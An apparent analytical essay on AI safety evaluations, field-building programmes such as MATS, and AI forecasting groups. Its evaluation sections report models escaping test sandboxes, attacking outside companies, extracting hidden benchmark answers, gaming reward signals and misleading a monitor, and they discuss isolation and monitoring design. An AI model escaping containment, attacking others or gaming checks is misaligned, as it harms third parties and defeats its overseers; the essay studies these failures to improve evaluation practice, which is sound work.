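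A better way to settle the dispute would be to give the same model both hacking tests and long, ordinary tasks, with and without its product safeguards, and count unauthorised actions per thousand hours. If these actions were about as common in ordinary work as in the tests, the tests would be revealing an existing danger, but if they nearly disappeared in ordinary work, the testers would be creating most of the danger. Investigators could also look for the cause of the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would address its causes.

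It also matters whether a sealed test would have found the same thing. Anthropic has since simulated the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, which put no outsider at risk, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But Anthropic built the simulation after it knew what to look for, and its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

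The evidence so far suggests that much of the models' tendency to misbehave came from training, and that the tests gave them an opportunity to act on it. If so, developers could have avoided most of the harm to third parties without giving up the tests. But they might have discovered the problem later than they did, because a model attacking a real company is much harder to dismiss than one misbehaving in a simulation.

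### How a test becomes a training target

A published test can enter a model's training data by accident. Researchers put the problems and answers online, and developers collect them along with other text from the web. OpenAI wrote a new hacking test for Astra because of this risk.

Developers can also train on a test deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more common. A hacking test with an automatic scorer already provides the task and the scoring program. Even a developer that never trains on the test can use its scores to choose between versions of a model, and this gradually favours whatever the test measures.

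Training a model on a score can also damage the quality the score is meant to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the exercises. These were Anthropic's own exercises rather than published tests, but training on a safety test could cause the same problem.

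The natural reply is that AI companies already have plenty of targets. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. If a company has 100,000 exercises (an invented figure), adding all of ExploitGym would increase the total by less than 1%. One more public test of programming or hacking therefore probably makes little difference to a leading developer.

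This reply is weaker for abilities that few customers would pay for, such as evading a monitor or designing a pathogen. A company may have few exercises for these abilities, so a good public test could be the best collection available. Smaller developers might also gain more from such a test because they can't afford to build as many exercises of their own.

A badly built test could do further damage if models are trained on it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. No publicly available model that Anthropic put through the same hacking simulations misbehaved as badly. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks would therefore be especially risky to train on if some can't be solved honestly.

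Evaluators also learn to draw out a model's abilities, for example by giving it better tools or more time. The same techniques can make the model more useful to customers and criminals. In the Hugging Face case, the agents that drove the attack used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. Developers have commercial reasons to find general techniques themselves, so outside testers' discoveries probably add little. But testers have good reason to keep private any technique that works mainly for weapons research.

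### What a published result gives away

Criminals who read that a model can carry out an attack learn that the attack is possible and which model to try. A detailed account of the method saves them most of the remaining work. Publishing the ExploitGym test caused documented harm, although the readers who misused it were AI agents. They used the public code to work out the hidden answers, and the paper gave them a reason to keep attacking Hugging Face.

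The case for restricting publication is strongest when nobody can fix the weakness. A software company can repair a flaw before the testers publish it, and OpenAI told the maker of its compromised internal service about one of the flaws the agents had used. No comparable repair exists for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous. Publication can also expose victims, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts.

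But secrecy would have hidden some of the break-ins themselves. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, and neither of the two victims it first reached had noticed the intrusion. Outsiders also need details to check a company's explanation. Anthropic's first account was too favorable to its models, and the company later released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. So there is a good case for quickly publishing that an incident happened, what harm it did and its likely cause, even when the method has to be withheld for a time.

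### Isolation, ownership and disclosure

Isolating the model is the most important way to prevent immediate harm from an evaluation. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to block internet access by default and to check the block before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. The model's instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", since the model may find that the second statement is false.

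One barrier isn't enough, because OpenAI's agents got through theirs using previously unknown flaws. If isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor independently misses one escape in ten, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. But the failures may not be independent. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A rule that blocks network traffic regardless of the model's reasoning would be a better second barrier than another monitor of the same kind.

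A test is less likely to become a training target if the people who hold it don't train models and keep most of the questions private. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raised concern about the separation between test holders and model developers. Independent holders still need good security. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in an outside firm's tests, and METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

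Testers can publish a few sample questions and the overall results while keeping the rest of the test private. They can share working methods first with the people who need to make repairs, and with the public afterward. If no repair is possible, an outside evaluator could examine the full evidence and publicly confirm or dispute the developer's conclusion without describing the method.

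## Training and recruiting people for AI safety

Independent evaluators and government institutes need staff who can test AI models, and AI companies hire from the same small pool. Field-building programmes try to enlarge that pool. But some of the people they bring in go on to make AI systems more powerful, and critics doubt that the programmes reduce risk at all.

### What the money pays for

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, calls this work capacity-building. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, a member of the team. The team covers several kinds of global catastrophe but now concentrates on AI. Its 11 staff are a third of the people who make AI grants at Coefficient Giving.

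Much of the money reaches people early in their careers. University groups run reading groups and introduce students to researchers. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's teach the basics, often online. Conferences and retreats let newcomers talk to professionals. Bergal also includes books, blogs and videos, but warns that few of these reach many people, whereas a workshop can change careers without being exceptionally good.

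Fellowships come later, and the best known is probably MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and non-profits. In summer 2026 MATS offered 12 weeks of research with a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. About 2,200 people applied for about 120 places, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. MATS has since moved to three programmes a year and added a track for people who want to start organisations or do field-building.

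### The multiplier argument

Suppose someone with 40 working years left spends one of them persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety, and the friend then does so for 40 years. Together they give the field 79 years of work instead of 40. This is the multiplier argument, and it depends on four premises:

1. Recruiters can reliably change what people do with their careers.
2. The recruits are about as able as the recruiter.
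3. The recruits would otherwise have done something much less useful.
4. The work they go into does more good than harm.

Let f be the share of a career that the recruiter gives up, n the number of recruits, and q their ability relative to the recruiter's. Let c be the share of a recruit's career that the field gains only because of the recruiting. Measured in careers like the recruiter's own, the result is

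(1 − f) + nqc,

so recruiting beats direct work when nqc is greater than f. In the example f is 1/40, and n, q and c are all 1. If the friend would have joined the field a year later anyway, c is also 1/40, and the recruiter only breaks even.

Real cases seem to fall at both ends of this range. Bergal asked people she considers successful what had influenced them. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, thought meeting people at Oxford who already worried about AI had perhaps saved her six months, though it also led to a summer fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn said Apollo Research, which he runs, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked these stories, so they don't show how often such effects occur.

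The multiplier also shrinks if AI systems will soon do most research themselves. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who start in the next year may never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If human work will matter for only three more years, a recruiter who spends six months finding someone, who then trains for a year, contributes 2.5 years of their own work and 1.5 years of the recruit's. The total is 4 years instead of 3, which is still a gain but a much smaller one. When someone else asked whether short timelines favour direct work over recruiting, the answer was that newcomers often do useful work in under a year, and that the worry is somewhat justified mainly for programmes aimed at high school students.

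Another commenter objected that people with a decade of experience in public health or feeding the homeless feel pressure to switch to AI regardless of their skills. The reply mentioned two doctors who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both points can be true. They bear on the third premise because a programme that recruits an experienced public health worker gives up more than one that recruits someone who would otherwise join a trading firm.

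### What the 2023 survey can show

The best evidence for the first premise is a survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and again in 2023. The 329 respondents in 2023 included employees of AI companies, staff of research, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people at an early stage. They named the four most important influences on their careers without being given a list of options. Bergal reports that 60% named a programme or organisation her team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20% and conferences on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) with 12%.

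These numbers would be surprising if career choices were mostly accidental, but they may be inflated. Coefficient Giving found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, which know the people they have influenced. The respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, so the funder's own programmes may have come to mind first. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for them.

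A deeper weakness of self-reports is that people don't know what they would have done otherwise. A student who already worries about AI is more likely to join a university group, and may later credit the group with a career they would have had anyway. If one person names four programmes, each might also count the whole career in its own evaluation.

The survey also covered only people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to. It can't show whether the 82 people who named a university group were among 500 members or 20,000, or how many members of the same groups now build more powerful models.

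Finally, the answers mostly reflect what programmes did from 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks more people now discover AI safety without first going through effective altruism. University groups may therefore matter less today, because students hear about the subject without them, or more, because more students are looking for a way into the field.

### Where MATS graduates go

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs in AI alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS had first reported 7% for capabilities, but that figure included people outside the survey's scope. Two more alumni working on capabilities replied too late to be counted. Including them would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves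 out other late replies.

The label "capabilities" is imprecise. Of the three alumni who chose it, one worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains the basic model, and another described start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

MATS later told prospective applicants that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. It said over 200 worked at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and METR, and 10% of the alumni had co-founded start-ups in the field.

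The least favourable figure also comes from MATS. Someone from the programme commented on Bergal's essay that MATS's long-run career records show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey implies about 35 to one among respondents with jobs. Alumni who moved into capabilities may have been less willing to answer a safety organisation's survey, and some may have moved after it. The career records are probably more reliable, although the comment gave no underlying counts.

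None of these figures measures what MATS changed. When MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done without it, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said working at a technology company on something else. They could choose more than one answer. MATS may have redirected some of the second group and helped the first do their intended work better. One respondent in the 2024 survey said that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

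MATS could answer the question more directly with an experiment, by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off and comparing those it admitted with those it turned away. If 80% of 100 admitted applicants later worked in safety, compared with 60% of 100 rejected ones, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32. Even one large programme could therefore produce a useful estimate. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, has discussed the idea and asked what the main benefits of knowing the result would be. One benefit would be that funders could use a measured number in the multiplier argument.

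### How much harm a capabilities worker would have to do

If a safety worker does g points of good and a capabilities worker does h points of harm, nine MATS graduates in the 8:1 proportion produce

8g − h.

The programme breaks even when h = 8g, meaning one capabilities worker does eight times as much harm as one safety worker does good. This assumes that nobody would have worked in AI without the programme. The table shows the case without that assumption for a hypothetical group of 90 graduates, 80 working in safety and 10 in capabilities.

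| What the graduates would otherwise have done | Safety workers gained | Capabilities workers gained | Harm per capabilities worker at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 would have worked outside AI | 80 | 10 | 8g |
| 40 would have worked in safety, 50 outside AI | 40 | 10 | 4g |
| 40 would have worked in safety, 10 in capabilities, 40 outside AI | 40 | 0 | None |
| 40 would have worked in safety, 20 in capabilities, 30 outside AI | 40 | −10 | None |

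In the last two rows, the programme can't do harm this way because it adds nobody to capabilities work. MATS argued in 2023 that this was nearly true of its own programme, because its typical scholar was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics and would probably have worked in AI anyway. It also paid less than an internship at an AI company would, to put off people mainly interested in money.

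MATS estimated at the time that one more safety researcher was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation and safety had more easy problems left to solve. The comment that gave the 8:1 ratio put the figure at about 100, while allowing that 10 "isn't crazy". If either figure is right, the programme does far more good than harm. But these are guesses about the median researcher by an organisation with an interest in the answer. The fellowship rejects about 95% of applicants, so the researchers it trains aren't median, and a job on Anthropic's pretraining team is more relevant to powerful AI than one in image generation.

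The calculation also assumes that everyone with a safety job reduces risk. Another commenter worried that alignment research may make today's models reliable enough to sell without solving the harder problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. Such research would speed up AI development while counting as safety work. Suppose 20 of the 80 safety workers in the first row each do as much harm as a capabilities worker. Then 60 people do good and 30 do harm, and the break-even point falls from 8g to 2g.

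### Whether a better ratio means less risk

Some defenders reply that safety is so neglected that adding equal numbers of people to safety and capabilities research would help. A commenter on Bergal's essay gave an invented example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10:1. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic.

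The arithmetic is right, but the ratio is an odd target, because a programme that sent 10 people into safety and 90 into capabilities would also improve it, from 10:1 to about 9.99:1.

Whether the ratio matters depends on how people think safety work reduces risk. Suppose dangerous AI arrives after 100,000 person-years of capabilities work. Without the programme, it is 10 years away, and safety researchers will complete 10,000 person-years of work before then. If the programme adds 500 people to each field, dangerous AI arrives almost six months sooner, but safety researchers complete about 14,300 person-years. If the total amount of safety research is what counts, this programme is clearly worthwhile. The lopsided programme adds only 0.1% to the total and brings dangerous AI forward by about a month.

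But more researchers can't speed up much of the preparation. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and RAND thought the strongest security might take around five years. Those efforts would lose six months and gain little from the extra safety researchers. Someone who expects institutions to provide most of the protection should therefore care more about the number of capabilities workers added than about the ratio.

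A few hundred people would probably change the arrival date less than this example suggests, because companies also depend on chips and electricity. One reply in the same discussion argued that AI now attracts so much money and talent that field-building is unlikely to speed it up as much as it may have in the past.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as costs

Averages can hide the effect of a single graduate who starts a company. People who feared dangerous AI helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter on Bergal's essay argued that if these companies count as results of field-building, then field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far, but the commenter wasn't sure that they should count.

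Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that anyone who draws the boundary that widely has to count the benefits as widely too. The same movement created a public record of people who worried about AI early and for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few sources people turn to for ideas about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the acceleration, though he also found it quite plausible that the net effect so far was strongly negative.

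Another reply was the stronger claim that without the movement, the world would have reached dangerous AI somewhat later but with less foresight, and would not have used the extra time well. That may be true, but it leaves out competition. Three companies whose founders all feared reckless AI development are now racing one another. Without the movement, there might have been fewer companies racing as well as fewer people preparing.

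Habryka's rule about counting corrects a one-sided calculation, but it doesn't establish whether the overall effect of field-building is positive. The rule is also an objection to defenders who credit field-building with every good safety organisation but call the companies a coincidence. To work out the overall effect, someone would need to know whether others would have founded similar companies soon afterwards, which no survey of graduates can show.

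The past matters to a funder today mainly because it could happen again. It has already happened on a smaller scale, when staff of Epoch AI left to found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. A fellowship with a track for founders is more likely to produce another organization like Apollo Research, but also another company like Mechanize.

### Where programmes send people

Habryka doubts that it makes sense to judge field-building as a whole. He thinks some programmes are predictably very good for the world and others predictably very bad, and that the bad ones undermine what the good ones have achieved. His best short test is what incentives people will face afterwards. Bad programmes send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, while good ones put them where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what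 is happening.

He called this a rough test with many exceptions, and didn't say in public which programmes fail it. He offered to register predictions about the two groups, which would be worth doing because nobody has yet checked whether his test sorts programmes correctly. Bergal partly agrees. She thinks people should judge field-building one programme at a time, and gives her own list of ways it can do harm, which are giving the public a distorted idea of the problem, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of effective altruism's main donors. Even so, she believes field-building has been very positive overall.

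MATS counts someone who joins an AI company's safety team as a success, but under Habryka's test the employer's incentives may matter more than the job title. MATS's 8:1 ratio therefore does little to resolve this disagreement unless MATS also reports how many of the eight work for companies that build frontier models, and what they do there.

### Safety jobs at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), argues that even genuine safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good on average. He gives four reasons. General safety methods can't keep up with models as the companies make them larger and connect them to more of the world. Safety research helps the companies make better products, and studying a dangerous ability can inspire colleagues to build it. Managers can reassign safety staff to commercial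 work. A visible safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

The first and third reasons could make a safety job useless, but a useless job wastes a career without adding to the danger. Only help with products and unearned credibility can make the job harmful. To see how harmful it would have to be, suppose that 40 of the 80 safety workers in the earlier example work at AI companies, and that each of the 10 capabilities workers does twice as much harm as an outside safety worker does good. If x is the value of a safety worker inside a company, compared with 1 for one outside, the total is

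40 + 40x − 20 = 20 + 40x.

The programme does good even if safety jobs at companies have no value. It does harm only if each of these jobs does more than half as much harm as an outside job does good (x below −0.5).

One commenter replied to Ellen that if a careful person refuses such a job, someone less able and less concerned about safety will take it. The company will then look almost as responsible but be somewhat less safe. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs might be worth taking, because managers can dismiss a safety researcher's warnings more easily than a worried engineer's.

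This answer is reasonable for one applicant but weaker for a programme that places hundreds of people, since a company might struggle to replace them all. Ellen made a similar point about 80,000 Hours, which lists vacancies at AI companies on its jobs board. He argued that if the charity and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would realise that it might need to start restricting the companies' work. A representative of 80,000 Hours disagreed that the safety jobs do harm, and said that even other roles at AI companies could be the best next step for some readers. After an earlier complaint from Ellen, the charity had removed one listing that looked too much like capabilities work but kept others he had questioned.

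Events since 2024 offer some evidence for each side. Before OpenAI came under public pressure, it failed to act on an internal team's warnings about its agents. Once it was under that pressure, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor safety test results. Safety staff seem to have had the most influence when outsiders were also applying pressure. If so, their value inside a company depends partly on whether enough people outside are willing to criticise it.

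### Standards and conformity

Rapid recruitment could also fill the field with people who don't understand the problem or repeat their mentors' views. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd describes an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement because it would lower the field's quality. AI companies then doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without sharing this worry. Kidd thinks introductory programmes can admit people freely as long as research funders and selective fellowships keep high standards.

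Selection works only if the later stages identify good candidates. It also creates a group of rejected applicants who have already invested in the field, and some may put their effort into impressing the selectors. In summer 2026, MATS had a language model screen applications and score those that passed. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that, for empirical research, the score gave 50% of the weight to research skills, 35% to technical ability and 15% to soft skills. Motivation was not scored separately, although applicants described theirs at the start and mentors made the final choice. In 2023, MATS had relied partly on applicants' concern about catastrophic risk to avoid training people for capabilities work. An able applicant who cares little about safety may now find it easier to get a place.

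MATS has also tried to discourage conformity. It told scholars to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them ("download but don't defer"), invited speakers who disagreed, and housed people from different research groups together. A month into the in-person phase, scholars had to write down which danger their project addressed and how the work would reduce it. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged from their mentor's.

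These measures may help within a programme, but they can't do much to change who joins it. In the 2023 survey, a quarter of respondents named a university group as a leading influence and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. People in a field that recruits through so few channels are more likely to share the same mistakes, and recruiting more people through those channels makes the mistakes harder to notice. Some of the projects Bergal would like to fund, such as events for people who disagree about AI and workshops for journalists and policymakers, could attract a wider range of people. However, these projects are less likely to produce the full-time safety researchers that programmes usually count as successes.

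## Forecasting and tracking AI progress

When very powerful AI arrives partly determines how much a newly trained researcher or a new government agency can achieve. Several organisations try to estimate the date and measure how fast AI systems are improving. Critics say this work draws money and people into AI development, and may encourage governments to race.

### Who makes the forecasts

Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, money and methods behind AI models, and builds benchmarks such as FrontierMath. METR tracks models' time horizons, but its tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models well.

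The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, writes scenarios, including *AI 2027*, and maintains a mathematical model of when AI will automate programming. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", as a slightly garbled but basically reasonable forecast of the following four years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record).

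These groups are among the main users of one another's work. The AI Futures Project considers METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, says both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* rely heavily on Epoch's research, though he disagrees with their conclusions.

### How a forecast could improve a decision

Suppose a government loses 2 points by building a new testing agency and gains 10 from it if powerful AI arrives within 15 years. The agency is worth building if the chance of that is above 20%. An official who puts the chance at 5% won't build it. If a forecast raises her estimate to 30%, she builds it, and her expected gain is 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 point. An official who already put the chance at 25% would have built it anyway, so he gains nothing from the forecast.

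Many preparations may be worthwhile even at a low probability of AGI soon, so people with very different forecasts should agree on them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly 20% by 2039, and this panel has relatively long timelines.

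Documented cases of a forecast improving a decision are hard to find. Sevilla says two senior people at Open Philanthropy, which funded Epoch, praised a paper on algorithmic progress because it directly informed their own models. This shows that a funder used the research, but not that the research led it to fund better projects.

Measurements can change forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. He lists METR's faster trend among his reasons for the change.

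Asking in advance what a result would mean is one way to connect measurements to decisions. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how progress and society would change under several hypothetical conditions. An official with such forecasts could plan a response before the result came in.

### What investors and AI companies learn

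Critics of Epoch say it tells investors how valuable AI could become, tells companies which bottlenecks to work around, and gives developers benchmarks to aim at. Developers do aim at some public benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Epoch did not create that benchmark.

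Leading developers probably learn little from published trends, because they know their own spending, sales and unreleased results. Outsiders have to guess at these. For example, when the AI Futures Project reviewed 2025, it couldn't rule out that some company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's.

Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue in 2025. AI Digest had asked 421 people to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most respondents were fairly new to AI work, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, an investor who relied on their forecast would have expected too little growth.

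Other investors have more to learn from forecasts. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm named after *Situational Awareness*, and by mid-2025 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, so a forecast can help raise money for bets on AI. But $1.5 billion is only about 0.2% of the capital spending that the four largest technology companies planned for 2026, and buying existing shares doesn't give a company new money.

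The objection applies better to research that solves a problem for developers. Sevilla has said that FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (training one model across several sites) plausibly speed up AI development, but he thinks the evidence they provide is worth the speedup. He may be right, but this trade-off means the projects need a justification beyond the general case for knowing more.

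### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to start Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data from which AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Its stated aim was "the full automation of the economy", and it later decided to focus on software engineering first.

Many people in AI safety were angry. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $9 million, and critics said that money meant to reduce AI risk had helped train people who would now increase it. Some assumed Mechanize would use evaluations developed at Epoch, though nobody showed that it had. Others worried people would no longer speak freely to forecasters who might later turn what they heard into a business.

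Defenders replied that the founders had been openly sceptical of the usual arguments about AI risk and expected automation to make people much richer. Nobody cited a promise the founders had broken. One defender disclosed that he had invested in the company.

Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said he had helped start the organisation to get evidence about AI and its dangers, and had become more sceptical of the dangers over the previous two years. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about a few developers becoming too powerful and ordinary people losing their wealth. He favoured slightly faster development, partly so that his parents and friends could benefit, but said he felt very nervous about this.

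He added that Epoch's staff ranged from very worried to sceptical. He said its managers had chosen not to discuss risks publicly because they disagreed among themselves, thought the evidence was too weak to write about, and didn't want to lose readers who doubted the risks. Epoch's critics replied that readers could take this silence from well-informed people as a sign that there was little to worry about.

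The dispute then turned to hiring. Some critics thought forecasting groups should hire people who share their funders' concerns, or who at least wouldn't use what they learned to speed up AI. An Epoch employee answered that this would create an intellectual bubble. If a group hires only people who already expect dangerous AI soon, its forecasts will mostly reflect that expectation.

A possible compromise is to screen for what people would do rather than what they predict. Someone can believe AGI is decades away and still think hastening it would be wrong. This is better than screening for predictions, but it doesn't remove the bias, because people who think AI is safe have little reason to accept such a condition. A broad rule against using an employer's information in ways the employer opposes would also be dangerous. It might have stopped Kokotajlo from using what he learned at OpenAI to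 warn people about the company.

It seems better to hire for accuracy, because a forecasting group that gives its funders comforting answers has little value. But its managers can still be selective about projects. One critic thought Epoch erred in pursuing projects such as tests of how well AI uses computers, not in hiring those three people. The direct harm from Mechanize may also be small, since leading developers already have plenty of their own training exercises.

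### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed OpenAI's support on December 20, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that OpenAI was funding the work.

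Besiroglu, then still at Epoch, said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented an earlier announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch then published the terms of access, promised to be more open with contributors, and began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

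There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But when outsiders first saw o3's score, they didn't know there was a promise to check. Hidden solutions are a better safeguard than a verbal agreement, because Epoch can compare a model's scores on problems with and without hidden solutions. However, with 50 problems, it can detect only a large difference. If a model solves 40% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

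Funders who worry about AI could influence a forecaster too. Sevilla said Epoch had full editorial control and had rejected topics that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. That is reassuring about individual reports, but a group that depends on one large funder may avoid some subjects without being asked. Having several funders with opposing interests, and naming them when a project begins, would help with both problems.

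### Whether scenarios encourage the race they describe

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both describe rapid progress and competition with China. A reader who learns that superintelligence may be a few years away, and that a rival could build it first, has a reason to hurry. That reader may accept the timeline and ignore the warnings.

There is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached influential people. Its authors counted almost a million visitors in the first few weeks and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026.

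None of this shows that the scenarios caused anyone to race. Vance's answer fits the objection, but he could easily have worried about China without reading *AI 2027*. Companies were investing heavily before either work appeared. An official document that cited one of the scenarios as a reason to move faster would be more convincing evidence, as would an official's account of changing a plan after reading one.

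Authors can influence how readers respond to a predicted date through their recommendations. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The AI Futures Project has used similar expectations about AI to argue for restraint, and in August 2026 it published proposals for controlling the pace of American development. So a scenario's effect probably depends as much on its policy advice and the reader's existing beliefs about China as on the date it predicts.

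### How accurate the forecasts have been

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the opposite error, saying that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress.

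| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
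| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |

Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted benchmark scores fairly well, but did much worse on revenue and public opinion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "High" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on these real-world effects than on benchmarks. This is a problem for the case for forecasting, because governments need to know about the effects more than about the scores.

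In the last row of the table, the experts did not expect a score of 33% until 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed. This looks like a large error, but the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. One reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The experts probably still underestimated progress, since an earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had done so on three other benchmarks.

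The 65% figure also depends on how progress is calculated. It averages categories of predictions, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Progress in METR's time horizon was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the project's model, but 66% when compared with a chart that the project had drawn incorrectly.

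*AI 2027* also assumed that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors now think the lead was two months at most. A reader who trusted the scenario would have overestimated how much time that company could spend on safety.

The groups disagree much more about the longer term. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, while the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects it in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Differences in definition don't explain much of the gap. The institute's definition requires AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project's definition requires AI as good as the top experts at virtually all mental tasks, which seems at least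 as hard.

A forecaster's success over one year is also weak evidence that they will be right about the next 20. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, had earlier built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a retrospective (quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) that she predicted spending and hardware costs well, but that she put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%, which ruined the model's estimate.

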